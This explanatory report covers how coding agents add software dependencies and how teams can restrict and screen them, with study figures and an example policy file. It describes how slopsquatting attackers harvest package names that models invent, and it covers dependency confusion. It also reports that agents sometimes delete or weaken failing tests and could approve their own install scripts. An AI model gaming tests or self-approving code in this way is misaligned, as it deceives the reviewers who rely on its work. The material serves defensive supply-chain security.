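# Restricting and screening the software packages that coding agents add

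## How a coding agent adds a dependency, and where it can be checked

A software package is reusable code that its maintainers publish under a name and version number. Most modern programs rely on many packages for jobs such as parsing dates or connecting to a database. A third-party package that a project uses is called a dependency of that project. Developers download packages from registries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. Some organisations also run private registries.

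Adding a dependency means running code that nobody on the project wrote, along with any other packages that code needs. Coding agents now often make this decision, which until recently was left to developers. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model plus a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its file edits and commands until the task is complete. Claude Code and OpenCode are two such agents. A team that wants to restrict or screen what an agent adds must do so at some point between the developer's request and the product's release, and the later it does so, the more may already have gone wrong.

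### From the prompt to the release

One prompt in Sharma and colleagues' test set is to set up a new Python project for a script that does heavy array and matrix computations. The prompt mentions no package. The model may write the arithmetic itself or choose a library such as NumPy, in which case it needs a package name and usually a version.

The agent can add its chosen package to the project in two ways. It can edit the manifest, the project file that declares dependencies (`requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml` in Python, `package.json` in JavaScript). Or it can run an install command such as `npm install react@19.3.1`, which downloads the package and records it in the manifest. If the command doesn't specify a version, the package manager installs the latest release. Some ecosystems have no install command. In GitHub Actions, for example, the model writes the version itself in a workflow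 file, which contains instructions for an automated build server.

It is unclear how often agents add dependencies. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to popular GitHub projects and found a new dependency in only 1.3% of them. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, used the same collection but covered more ecosystems, and counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents, 45% of them additions. That is roughly eleven times as many additions as Twist and Zhang found, and the wider coverage doesn't obviously explain the gap. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in just nine of 7,480 TypeScript changes. That looks suspiciously low, so 1.3% is probably best treated as a minimum.

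The manifest often declares a version range. Ranges rely on semantic versioning, a convention for three-part version numbers that npm recommends to publishers but that maintainers do not always follow. Under this convention, a move from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 should contain only bug fixes, a move to 1.1.0 should add features without breaking existing uses, and a move to 2.0.0 may break them. In npm's notation, `~1.0.4` accepts later bug fixes and `^1.0.4` also accepts new features.

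A part of the package manager called the resolver then turns the ranges into one definite set of versions. pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains the process with an imaginary package, tea, that needs a spoon and a cup. The resolver picks the newest tea, reads its requirements, picks the newest spoon and cup, and continues until two choices conflict. It then backtracks and tries an older cup. Tea is a direct dependency because the project names it. The spoon and the cup are transitive dependencies, which are installed only because tea needs them and which neither the developer nor the model asked for by name.

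During resolution, pip has to download packages to find out what they depend on, so it can fetch several versions that it never installs. Even downloading a source distribution, a Python package that the user's machine must build, can be risky. The blog post *Python packaging* warns that pip will try to build the package, which can run arbitrary code.

A lockfile records the packages that the package manager selected. npm's *package-lock.json* lists the exact tree of packages, and for each one it can include the version, the address it came from, a hash of the downloaded file, the licence, and a flag if the package has install scripts. npm writes this file automatically, while a team that uses pip can create one with a separate tool such as pip-tools. Teams commit the lockfile with their code so that everyone installs the same packages. It is a far better record than the manifest for screening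 an agent's work because it includes transitive dependencies.

Install scripts deserve particular attention because they run during installation, before the project has used the package. Many have a legitimate purpose, such as compiling a component for the local machine. npm used to run them automatically. GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that they would run only if the project explicitly allows them, and *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed the change in July. The same release stops npm from fetching dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. These changes protect only projects that have upgraded. Even then, the list of allowed scripts is in `package.json`, the same file an agent edits to add a dependency, so an agent with free use of the command line could presumably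 approve a script for itself.

Once the packages are installed, the agent runs the project's tests, which execute the new code. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main code. At this stage, colleagues can review the changes and automatic checks can flag problems. After the merge, the team builds the software and releases it.

A pull request gives reviewers a chance to notice an odd package name, but many pull requests from agents may go unreviewed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found review records for between 5.4% (Codex) and 51.2% (Copilot) of their pull requests. Pull requests without a record may still have been reviewed, but a team should check its own habits before relying on review. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that reviewers concentrate on the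 change they asked for and overlook edits to lockfiles. It ranks this as the most common review failure with coding agents but offers no data for the ranking.

### Five different faults

People tend to speak of "bad packages" as if they were one problem. There are at least five, and they call for different evidence.

- A known-vulnerable version contains a flaw that someone has described in a published advisory. The maintainers are honest, and a later release has often fixed the flaw already, so the usual remedy is a different version number.
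- A malicious package contains code that somebody wrote to do harm, such as stealing passwords. The author may have published it for that purpose, or an attacker may have taken over a respected project. Changing the version may not be enough, since the code could already have run.
- A package that does not exist is a name the model made up. At first the install simply fails. The danger comes when an attacker registers the invented name and waits for the next agent to ask for it.
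- An unmaintained package may work perfectly and have no advisory against it. The trouble is that nobody will repair the next flaw.
- A package with an incompatible licence can be excellent code. Its legal terms conflict with those of the project or with the way the company distributes its product.

A check for one of these gives little information about the rest. A scanner that compares versions with advisories will pass a malicious package published that morning, because no advisory exists yet. Approving packages by name can still let the agent install a ten-year-old version of an acceptable package.

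### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Tests check whether software does what its developers expect. A vulnerable library behaves as expected until an attacker sends it an input that the tests don't include. Malicious code can run during installation and leave the advertised functions intact, and an attacker who registers an invented package name can publish a working library under it. A program's behaviour also does not reveal whether a package has been abandoned or what its licence terms are.

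Singla and colleagues give the example of an agent that must repair failing date-parsing tests in a project that already has a suitable library. The agent could still make the tests pass by adding a second library, and a benchmark that scores only tests would count this as a success. In their data, agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of additions and updates, against 1.64% for humans, and ordinary test results would not have distinguished those versions from safe ones.

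Tests can miss even ordinary bugs in dependencies because they exercise only part of the dependency code a project uses. Hejderup and Gousios (*Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, 2021) studied 521 well-tested Java projects and found that tests covered 58% of calls to direct dependencies and 20% of calls to transitive ones. Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (*FIKA*, 2026) found that existing tests in eight Java projects reached on average 54% of the places where the project's own code calls a library.

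A test can also run a line of code without detecting that it is broken. In Hejderup's talk *Are Project Tests Enough for Automated Dependency Updates?*, which covered 262 Java projects, the average test suite caught 47% of faults deliberately planted in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. Tests are designed to catch functional faults like these, so they are unlikely to do better with deliberately hidden code. All of these numbers come from Java, and other languages may differ.

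Agents can also change the tests. OWASP warns that they sometimes delete failing tests or weaken what the tests require, and argues that a passing suite gives no independent assurance when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

### What changes when an agent does the choosing

Developers have always picked poor packages, but one difference with coding agents is that a model's training data ends at some date. Unless the agent looks up the current release, it uses a version from its training data, and security advisories may have been issued for that version since. A developer's project falls behind gradually as new releases come out, whereas an agent can start a new project several versions behind. Sharma and colleagues saw both agents they tested write `actions/checkout@v4` into GitHub workflows when the latest release was v7.0.1.

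Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file, but people stopped paying attention to what they were approving, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. In August 2026, the company made automatic approval the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A classifier now checks each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Installing a plausible-looking package does not obviously fit any of those descriptions, and the article gives no separate figure for package installs.

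Bringing back human approval would probably help less than one would like. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own code. Still, an unfamiliar package name looks much less suspicious than a clearly dangerous command, so tired users seem unlikely to do better with it.

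The last difference is that an agent can go from naming a package to executing it within one loop, with nobody watching. A developer about to run an install command at least has a chance to open the registry page and see that the package is a week old with a handful of downloads. Update bots such as Dependabot, which propose newer versions of outdated dependencies, act too late to replace that check. As Sharma and colleagues point out, they detect a dependency only after someone has pushed it to the repository, by which time the agent has already built and run code that uses it.

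### Where a check can act

Earlier checks prevent more, but they have less information. A program that inspects the manifest before the agent writes it can read a package's name and version range, but not its transitive dependencies or the exact version the resolver will pick. A registry proxy, a server between the agent and the public registries, can inspect every package the agent requests through it. A merge check, an automatic test that a pull request must pass, can read the whole lockfile, but by then the code has run on the agent's machine. Only a check that continues after release can catch advisories published later.

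When an agent edits the manifest directly, the edit and the install are separate steps, and a team can check each one. An install command does both, so a team has to cover both with a single check before the command runs.

| Point of the check | What the check can examine | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the write | Package names and version ranges in the proposed manifest | The model has chosen a package; nothing has reached the disk |
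| Before the install | The install command, the manifest and any existing lockfile | After a hand edit, the manifest declares the package; with an install command, the project is still unchanged |
| At download | Each requested package and version, including transitive dependencies | The resolver has started choosing; packages that passed earlier may already have run build code |
| Before the merge | The full lockfile, the licences and every changed file | Permitted install scripts have run, and tests may have executed the new code; the main code is still unchanged |
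| After release | The released versions, compared with new advisories and signs of abandonment | Users are running the software, and removing the package requires a new release |

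## How often agents choose vulnerable or non-existent packages

### Vulnerable versions in real pull requests

Singla and colleagues at Purdue University made the most detailed count of vulnerable versions in agents' work. They took 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by humans, from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories, and extracted 117,062 changes to manifests across seven package ecosystems. They looked up the version of every added or updated package in ecosyste.ms, a database of published advisories. They counted a version as vulnerable only if an advisory predated the pull request, so that flaws disclosed later would not count against either group.

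| Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, vulnerable versions | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions with a patched release already available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable versions that need a major upgrade | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
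| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents picked a vulnerable version about once in 41 choices, and humans about once in 61. The agents' rate is 1.5 times the humans', but the absolute gap is only eight extra vulnerable versions per thousand choices. Roughly 800 of the agents' 924 vulnerable versions already had a patched release that a lookup at the time would have found.

The agents' mistakes were also harder to fix. More than a third needed a major upgrade, which under semantic versioning may break the project's code. A bug-fix release was enough for 20.3% of them, compared with 40.4% of human mistakes. This could be because models recall versions from old training data, but Singla and colleagues did not test that explanation.

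Most of the difference in net effect between agents and humans comes from agents fixing vulnerabilities less often. Agents fixed a vulnerability in 2.82% of their removals and updates, compared with 5.85% for humans. At the human rates, agents would have introduced about 307 fewer vulnerable versions and made about 888 more fixes.

Agents and humans brought in critical advisories, the most severe grade, at practically the same rate. Agents brought in 290, or 7.7 per thousand packages added or updated, and humans 305, or 7.6 per thousand. Critical advisories make up a larger share of the humans' total, 23.3% against 12.0% for agents, because humans brought in far fewer advisories of the next two grades. Per thousand packages, humans brought in 7.1 high-severity advisories against the agents' 16.7, and 14.7 moderate ones against 33.7. These figures count advisories, and one version can have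 several. The agents' 924 affected versions had 2,418 advisories between them, and the humans' 659 had 1,309.

So the data provide no evidence that agents are more likely than humans to introduce critical flaws. They do suggest that agents fix fewer, since human changes fixed 850 critical advisories and agent changes fixed 229.

Singla and colleagues do not know whether the agents and humans worked on similar tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context. Dividing changes by pull requests gives 1.6 dependency changes per agent pull request and 9.6 per human one, which strongly suggests that the tasks differed. The human pull requests probably include a lot of deliberate maintenance, which would tend to fix old flaws. A few very large pull requests could also shift the human percentages considerably.

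The 2.46% figure covers only direct dependencies, so it misses vulnerable packages that those dependencies bring in. It may also overcount, because a manifest entry such as `^1.2.0` can install a later, fixed release. The figure comes from 2025 agents, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. It still seems a fair rough estimate for agents working in established projects, but the claim that agents choose worse than humans is much less certain.

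### Why Endor Labs reports 49%

Plate and Compagna (2025) report far more alarming figures in *State of Dependency Management 2025*: 49% of the dependency versions that coding agents imported had known vulnerabilities, 34% did not exist in any registry, and only one in five was safe. Both work for Endor Labs, which sells dependency screening, including a product that, according to the company's *Hallucinated Packages* (2026), can block malware when an agent runs `npm` or `pip install`. This commercial interest doesn't justify dismissing the figures, but it is a reason to examine how the company got them.

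The researchers tested recommendations for packages on PyPI, npm, Maven and NuGet (the .NET registry). According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, they used one coding tool, Cursor, with three models, and compared runs with and without external tools. The rate of non-existent versions ranged from 15.5% to 33.7%. The rate of vulnerable versions ranged from 44% to 49% depending on the model, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*. Both headline figures therefore appear to be the highest rates in their ranges.

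Even 44% is about eighteen times the Purdue rate. This may be partly because Endor Labs counted what the tool recommended, whereas Singla and colleagues counted what agents put into a pull request. A version that does not exist makes the install fail, and an agent that sees the error can try another, so few such versions should reach a pull request.

Vulnerable versions install without errors, so this filter does not catch them. For these, where the agent gets the version number probably matters more. Resilient Cyber points to the models' training cut-off dates, and old versions are common. Sharma and colleagues found stale versions at rates of 29% and 39%, though a stale version is not necessarily vulnerable. But an agent in a real repository often does not need to recall a version, because it can run an install command that fetches the latest release or copy the version used elsewhere in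 the repository. About 36% of the agents' choices in the Purdue data were updates to existing dependencies, which normally move to a newer release.

These explanations fit the two methods, but neither team tested them. Agents that work in established repositories with access to a registry probably have a rate nearer 2.46%. Endor Labs' figures could be more accurate for a model that writes a new project's manifest from memory, with no way to check it.

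In Endor Labs' own tests, the share of recommended package versions that were safe rose from roughly 20% to 57% when agents had tools for checking packages, but more than four in ten were still unsafe.

### Invented versions and invented names

Plate and Compagna's 34% figure is about non-existent versions, which can belong to real packages. For example, if a model specifies version 4.9.2 of a real library whose latest release is 4.8, only the version is made up. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Hidden Dependency Risk of AI-Written Code* describes the 34% as the share of suggested dependencies that "didn't exist at all in public registries", which could lead readers to think the packages themselves were made up.

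Another vendor's results suggest that invented versions could account for much of the 34%. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* covers 36,870 upgrade recommendations for real dependencies, of which 27.76% named a version that does not exist. Digital Today reports that the recommendations came from OpenAI's GPT-5 between June and August 2025. Sonatype sells a product that supplies agents with current version data, so, like Endor Labs, it has a commercial interest in these findings. In Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, the rate falls from about one in four for earlier models to one in sixteen for the best newer one. Some of that improvement may come from the newer models more often advising no change, since such advice cannot contain an invented version.

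Invented package names are a greater security risk than invented versions. Only someone with publishing rights to a package can release a new version of it, so an invented version usually causes nothing worse than a failed install. But the first person to register an invented name can publish any code under it.

The usual term for inventing a name is package hallucination. A language model produces a likely continuation of the text before it and does not consult a registry unless it has a tool for doing so. It can therefore combine familiar parts into a name that looks right. In one case that Churilov, an independent researcher, recorded, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and on the next line correctly imported `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. (The `@opentelemetry` prefix already belongs to someone, so an outsider could not register that particular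 name.)

Attackers can exploit this without any contact with the victim. They ask a popular model many programming questions, collect the package names it gives that aren't in any registry, and publish malware under some of them. When the model later gives one of those names to someone else, the package manager installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that the model queries for this kind of search cost about $1,160.

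Slopsquatting resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular packages. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented, and a check for similar names would have flagged the 54 that were a single character away from a registered package. Endor Labs therefore goes too far in claiming that such checks miss slopsquatting because no human mistyped anything. The checks would also flag many legitimate packages, however, because there are about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm.

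### How often models invent names

The standard reference is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025), which used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million package references in those samples, 440,445 (19.7%) named packages that did not exist, and these contained 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The widely quoted 19.7% describes an older generation of models, from 2023 and 2024, and the weaker models raised it.

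Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models.

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Share of answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, no longer stands out, but the best model of 2026 did no better than the best of 2024. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result. GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in one column and best in the other largely because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

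These rates come from models that answered in a single response. Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry, and such agents should do better. He also notes that the prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may have entered the models' training data and lowered the rates.

Deciding whether a package name is invented is hard. Churilov's first versions reported rates about a quarter higher than the corrected version, partly because the name in a Python import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, code that imports `yaml` needs a package called PyYAML. He had also relied on old lists of packages, which lacked recent registrations. In the corrected version, he checked each name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds.

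Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found a different error: a naive check counts modules such as `os` and `math` as invented because they come with Python and appear in no registry. In their data, this raised the measured hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3% under default settings, and by as much as 9.4 percentage points with one of the defences they tried. They conclude that earlier work overstated the problem by similar amounts. Churilov's results cast doubt on that conclusion, at least for the Spracklen line of studies, because he looked for built-in modules among his candidate names and found none.

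### How often attackers register the names

Churilov recorded 2,282 different invented package names. About six months later, people had registered 25 of them (1.1%). One of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them so that attackers couldn't.

His list of names that every model invents was published by mistake the day after he had disclosed it privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. This let him test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of 87 published names, while 2 of 101 similar unpublished names were registered. With groups this small, the comparison could reliably detect only a jump in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%.

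If 4.5% of package mentions are invented and 1.1% of invented names gain an owner within six months, roughly one mention in 2,000 leads to a package that someone has since registered. This is far rarer than choosing a vulnerable version, which Singla and colleagues found in one of every 41 choices. But the calculation assumes that attackers choose names at random, and a sensible attacker would register the invented names that models repeat most. A malicious package can also do damage during installation, while many known vulnerabilities can be exploited only under particular conditions.

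At least 23 package names that Churilov's models suggested had hosted malware before his experiment, and the registries had since removed it.

### Defences inside the model

Djire and colleagues tested seven ways to make a model invent fewer package names without retraining it. Five of them change how the model selects the next piece of text. The simplest, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. In the sixth, self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer up to five times. The seventh, retrieval, looks up packages in the registry and adds five relevant ones to the prompt.

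Eight small open models received 1,000 tasks in each of four languages: Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Without a defence, 29.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. Retrieval reduced the average to 18.1% and gave the best result in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Greedy decoding and self-refinement both reached 25.6%. Some of the more elaborate decoding methods raised the rate, and DoLa averaged 38.0%.

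The average for retrieval obscures its poor results in JavaScript, where it increased the rate of invented packages for seven of the eight models. For Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, the rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm index or the retrieval settings caused the increase. A team cannot assume that a lookup that works for Python will work for other languages.

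A defence can also score well by making the model recommend fewer packages, so Djire and colleagues measured whether the recommended packages suited the task. They compared them with packages whose descriptions were similar to that of the package each prompt was based on. Greedy decoding gave the best balance between avoiding invented names and making useful suggestions.

In a harder test, the prompts told the model to install a package that does not exist. An agent could meet the same situation through a mistaken tutorial or a malicious issue report. Mistral 7B, the best model in the ordinary test, invented 7.6% to 24.9% of its packages in that test, depending on the language, and 46.6% to 76.6% in the harder one. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but that rate was often still high. In Ruby, no defence brought any model's rate below 55%.

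These models have between one and eight billion parameters and start from much higher rates than the ones Churilov tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial agents. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) also gives some support for the advantage of retrieval. It studies the same fault in the names of skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. With four open-weight models and 2,000 prompts, retrieval cut the rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%.

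A model can learn from a registry lookup only whether a package name exists, so the lookup can't expose an invented name once an attacker has registered it.

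## Writing the list of approved packages

A list of approved packages also blocks a package whose name a coding agent invented and an attacker later registered, because nobody in the organisation approved it. OWASP recommends keeping such a list but does not explain how to write one.

Each entry in the list needs fields that a script can compare with the package an agent tries to install, so that the script can allow or reject it. An instruction such as "Prefer well-known date libraries" can't be enforced this way, and a model may not follow it.

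### What an entry contains

The same name can belong to unrelated packages in different registries, so each entry starts with the ecosystem, followed by the normalised name, which is the registry's standard spelling. PyPI ignores capitals and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops alike, so `Python_Dateutil` and `python-dateutil` are the same package. npm treats `date-fns` and `date_fns` as different names. The script therefore needs a separate normalising rule for each ecosystem.

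A package's permitted source matters as much as its name, because package managers can also fetch code from private registries, Git repositories and plain web addresses. npm also supports aliases, which let a manifest declare `react` but install a different package under that name. The script therefore has to check the package's real name and download address, not just the name in the manifest. Bun, a JavaScript package manager, applies a similar rule to install scripts. According to *install script allowlists* (2026), it comes with a list of well-known packages whose scripts it will run, but only if the packages come from the npm registry.

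The version rule sets which releases the approval covers. A hash is stricter because it identifies one exact file, so it makes sense only in an entry that approves a single version. That entry may need several hashes, because PyPI often holds a separate file for each operating system. If an entry approves a range of versions, the hashes belong in the lockfile.

The list records each package's permitted use as either production or development. A testing tool that never reaches customers raises fewer licence questions, and its flaws are harder for outsiders to exploit. Malicious code in that tool would still run on developers' machines, where it may find passwords and keys, so a development-only package needs the same checks on name and source as a production package.

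The last three fields are an owner, a reason and a review date. A script doesn't need them, but people do when they later decide whether an entry should stay. OWASP wants a human owner for every change that an AI tool makes, and a record of who approved it and which tool and model version produced it. Digg Sweden's *Using open source*, a government checklist, requires teams to note how long a project will provide security updates and to plan an upgrade before the updates end. If the maintainers publish an end date, it is a natural upper limit for the review date.

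### Approved lists, forbidden lists and automatic criteria

The strictest design refuses every package that is not on the list. Its main drawback is the time people spend on requests, which is hard to predict. For a team that receives 200 agent pull requests a month, Twist and Zhang's results imply about three new dependencies, while Singla and colleagues' results imply about 140, although many would already be on the list. The design also doesn't detect changes after approval, because a package's entry stays the same if an attacker takes over the project or its maintainers abandon it.

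A forbidden list permits every package that isn't on it. It takes little effort to run and rarely interrupts anyone, but it can't stop new malware or cover every package name that a model might invent, because no team could list these in advance. It is still useful for recording packages that the organisation has rejected, preferably with a suggested replacement for the agent to use.

The remaining design permits any package that passes automatic checks. OWASP's warning signs are a reasonable starting point: very few downloads, a creation date within the past 30 days, or a single maintainer with no other packages. *How to Select an Open-Source Software* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, suggests checking whether a project has a security contact and a public procedure for handling vulnerabilities, and how quickly it fixes critical ones. ANSSI adds that any project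 can expect some vulnerabilities over its lifetime. A rule that counted every past advisory against a package would therefore penalise projects for disclosing their flaws.

With criteria, nobody has to decide on each package, but someone has to set the thresholds and deal with good packages that fail them, such as the many sound libraries with only one maintainer. The data also change, so a package may pass one day and fail the next. The script needs a rule for when a data source is offline, and refusing the package is safer. The main weakness is that most of these criteria measure reputation. A popular package still has a good reputation just after an attacker takes it over, and an attacker can also wait 30 days and inflate the download count. The criteria also can't show whether the project needs the package at all.

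For most teams, the best approach is probably an approved list for direct dependencies, automatic criteria for transitive ones, and a short forbidden list that overrides both. The team must also decide how company-wide and project lists combine. In Bun, adding one package to a project's own list of trusted packages replaces the built-in list, so the default approvals no longer apply. Unexpectedly replacing an approved list causes unnecessary refusals, but replacing a forbidden list would silently permit packages that the company had banned.

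### Transitive dependencies

If a project declares 15 packages and its lockfile contains 400, an approved list that covers only the 15 leaves 96% of the installed packages unlisted. This is a serious gap. The *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025), from the industry body Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), points out that an attacker can get in just as well through a transitive dependency.

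Listing all 400 at exact versions closes the gap but makes routine updates fail. An update to one direct dependency might change 20 transitive ones, and someone would have to approve all 20 before the project could receive the update, even if it was an urgent security fix. People in that position will tend to approve everything in bulk, so the list will provide little protection.

One compromise is to list direct dependencies by name and admit transitive ones if they pass the automatic criteria. This takes little work, but it misses any problems that those criteria miss.

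When a team approves a direct dependency, it can also save a list of the names of all the packages that dependency brings in. Later versions of those packages then need no new approval, but any package not on the list does. This helps against an attacker who takes over a trusted package and hides malicious code in a new dependency, as happened in 2018 when the popular npm package event-stream gained a malicious dependency called flatmap-stream. The check would not detect malicious code in a new version of a package already on the list.

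A team can combine either approach with a stricter rule for install scripts. Most packages don't need to run code during installation, so a team can realistically list every one that does, including transitive dependencies. Bun and Deno already block these scripts unless the package has permission, and newer versions of Yarn can do the same. Teams should approve each package by name, because one of Bun's commands for trusting a package can also trust its transitive dependencies.

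A package installed as a transitive dependency should not automatically count as approved for direct use. An agent may find it and import it in the project's code, though no one has decided that the project should rely on it. The code then breaks if the package that needed the dependency drops it.

### Requests for unlisted packages

Before evaluating a new package, people should ask whether the project needs it. OpenSSF's guide begins with this question and suggests looking first at components the project already has. The standard library, the code that comes with the programming language, is also worth checking. For example, Node.js has had a built-in `fetch` function since version 18, but a lot of older code installs `node-fetch` for the same job, and a model trained on that code may do so too.

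For encryption, and for code that reads files from untrusted sources, a well-maintained library is usually a better choice than code the agent writes itself. An agent that can't install an encryption library might write its own encryption, which is likely to be worse, and no public advisory will warn the team about its flaws.

When an agent requests a package, it should give the ecosystem, exact name, version and source, and state whether the package is for production or development and which task requires it. The agent should also name the function it needs and list the standard-library modules and existing dependencies it considered. Models can write a persuasive case for almost any package, so these details have to be specific enough for a reviewer to check.

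A program, not the model, should supply the remaining facts: the package's age, licence and known vulnerabilities, and the other packages it would install. In a throwaway copy of the project, `npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts <package>` updates the manifest and lockfile without installing anything. The Python equivalent is `pip install --dry-run --only-binary :all: --report plan.json <package>`. The `--only-binary` option stops pip from building packages, because building them could run their code.

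Somebody other than the agent has to decide which packages to approve, and OWASP warns against accepting an AI review in place of a human one. But human approval is also weak if it is just another prompt during a coding session, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. Requests are better made as pull requests against the policy file, because a reviewer can read them separately from the coding task and they leave a record. The periods below are starting points, not an established standard.

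| Request | Who decides | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New package that passes the automatic criteria | A developer who knows the project but did not start the agent's task | One year, or until security updates end if that is sooner |
| Package that fails a criterion, or that handles passwords, encryption or customer data | The same developer and someone from the security team | Six months |
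| Package with a licence that is not on the permitted list | Whoever handles the company's legal questions | For the named product and version only |
| Version with a known vulnerability that the project can't yet avoid | The security team | 30 days, for that version and that advisory only |

When an approval expires, the check should refuse new uses and notify the owner but leave existing builds alone. Otherwise a missed review date could block an urgent fix. While a package is awaiting approval, the agent can work on something else or stop. It must not copy the package's source code into the project, because checks based on package names would not find it.

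### An example policy file

This file is for a Python project at an imaginary company, Acme, which keeps its own packages in a private registry called `internal`. The format is only an example.

```yaml
default:
  direct: refuse
  transitive: criteria

criteria:
  source: pypi
  minimum_age_days: 14
  known_vulnerabilities: none
  licences: [MIT, BSD-3-Clause, Apache-2.0]
  prebuilt_only: true

forbidden:              # direct and transitive
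  - ecosystem: python
    name: pycrypto
    reason: No release since 2013; use cryptography

approved:
  - ecosystem: python
    name: python-dateutil
    source: pypi
    versions: ">=2.9,<3"
    hashes: lockfile
    use: production
    owner: j.moreau
    reason: Reads dates in customers' files
    review: 2027-09-01

  - ecosystem: python
    name: acme-billing
    source: internal
    versions: ">=4.1,<5"
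    hashes: lockfile
    use: production
    owner: s.adeyemi
    reason: Shared invoicing code
    review: 2027-03-01
```

An agent now makes three requests, and the first of them leads to a fourth.

1. The agent runs `pip install Python_Dateutil`. The check normalises the name, finds the entry, and confirms that the file comes from PyPI and that its version is in the permitted range. It allows the install.

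2. The agent runs `pip install arrow` to get another date library. The list has no entry for `arrow`, so the check refuses and tells the agent how to file a request. A reviewer would probably turn it down, since the project already has `python-dateutil`.

3. The agent runs `pip install acme-billing` on a machine where pip searches both the private registry and PyPI. An outsider has published version 4.99 of a package called `acme-billing` on PyPI. pip gives the private registry no priority and picks the highest version, which is the outsider's. The name and version both satisfy the policy, but the source does not, so the check refuses. This is a known attack called dependency confusion, so the check should alert the security team and not invite a request.

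4. `python-dateutil` needs a package called `six`, which has no entry. Because `six` is a transitive dependency here, the check applies the criteria. It allows a prebuilt release from PyPI that is at least 14 days old, has a permitted licence and has no known vulnerability. The lockfile records the version and hash. If the agent later ran `pip install six`, the check would refuse, because `six` would then be a direct dependency.

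A check that reads only the command would miss both `six` and the problem with `acme-billing`. Enforcing this file requires the resolver's output or a registry proxy.

### What EU law requires

Companies that sell software in the EU will soon have a legal duty to choose components carefully. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Its Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components, so that none of them weakens the security of the finished product. This expressly includes open-source components that nobody sells. The duty falls on the manufacturer, so it presumably applies whether a developer or an agent chose the package.

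The duty does not apply yet. The act's reporting obligations have applied since 11 September 2026, but its main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The maximum fine for breaking the act's rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

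Recital 34, part of the act's explanatory introduction, gives four examples of due diligence. A manufacturer can check whether the component has a CE marking, which declares that it conforms with the act, review its history of security updates, search public vulnerability databases, or carry out extra security tests. Under the recital, the manufacturer should do one or more of these, depending on the risk.

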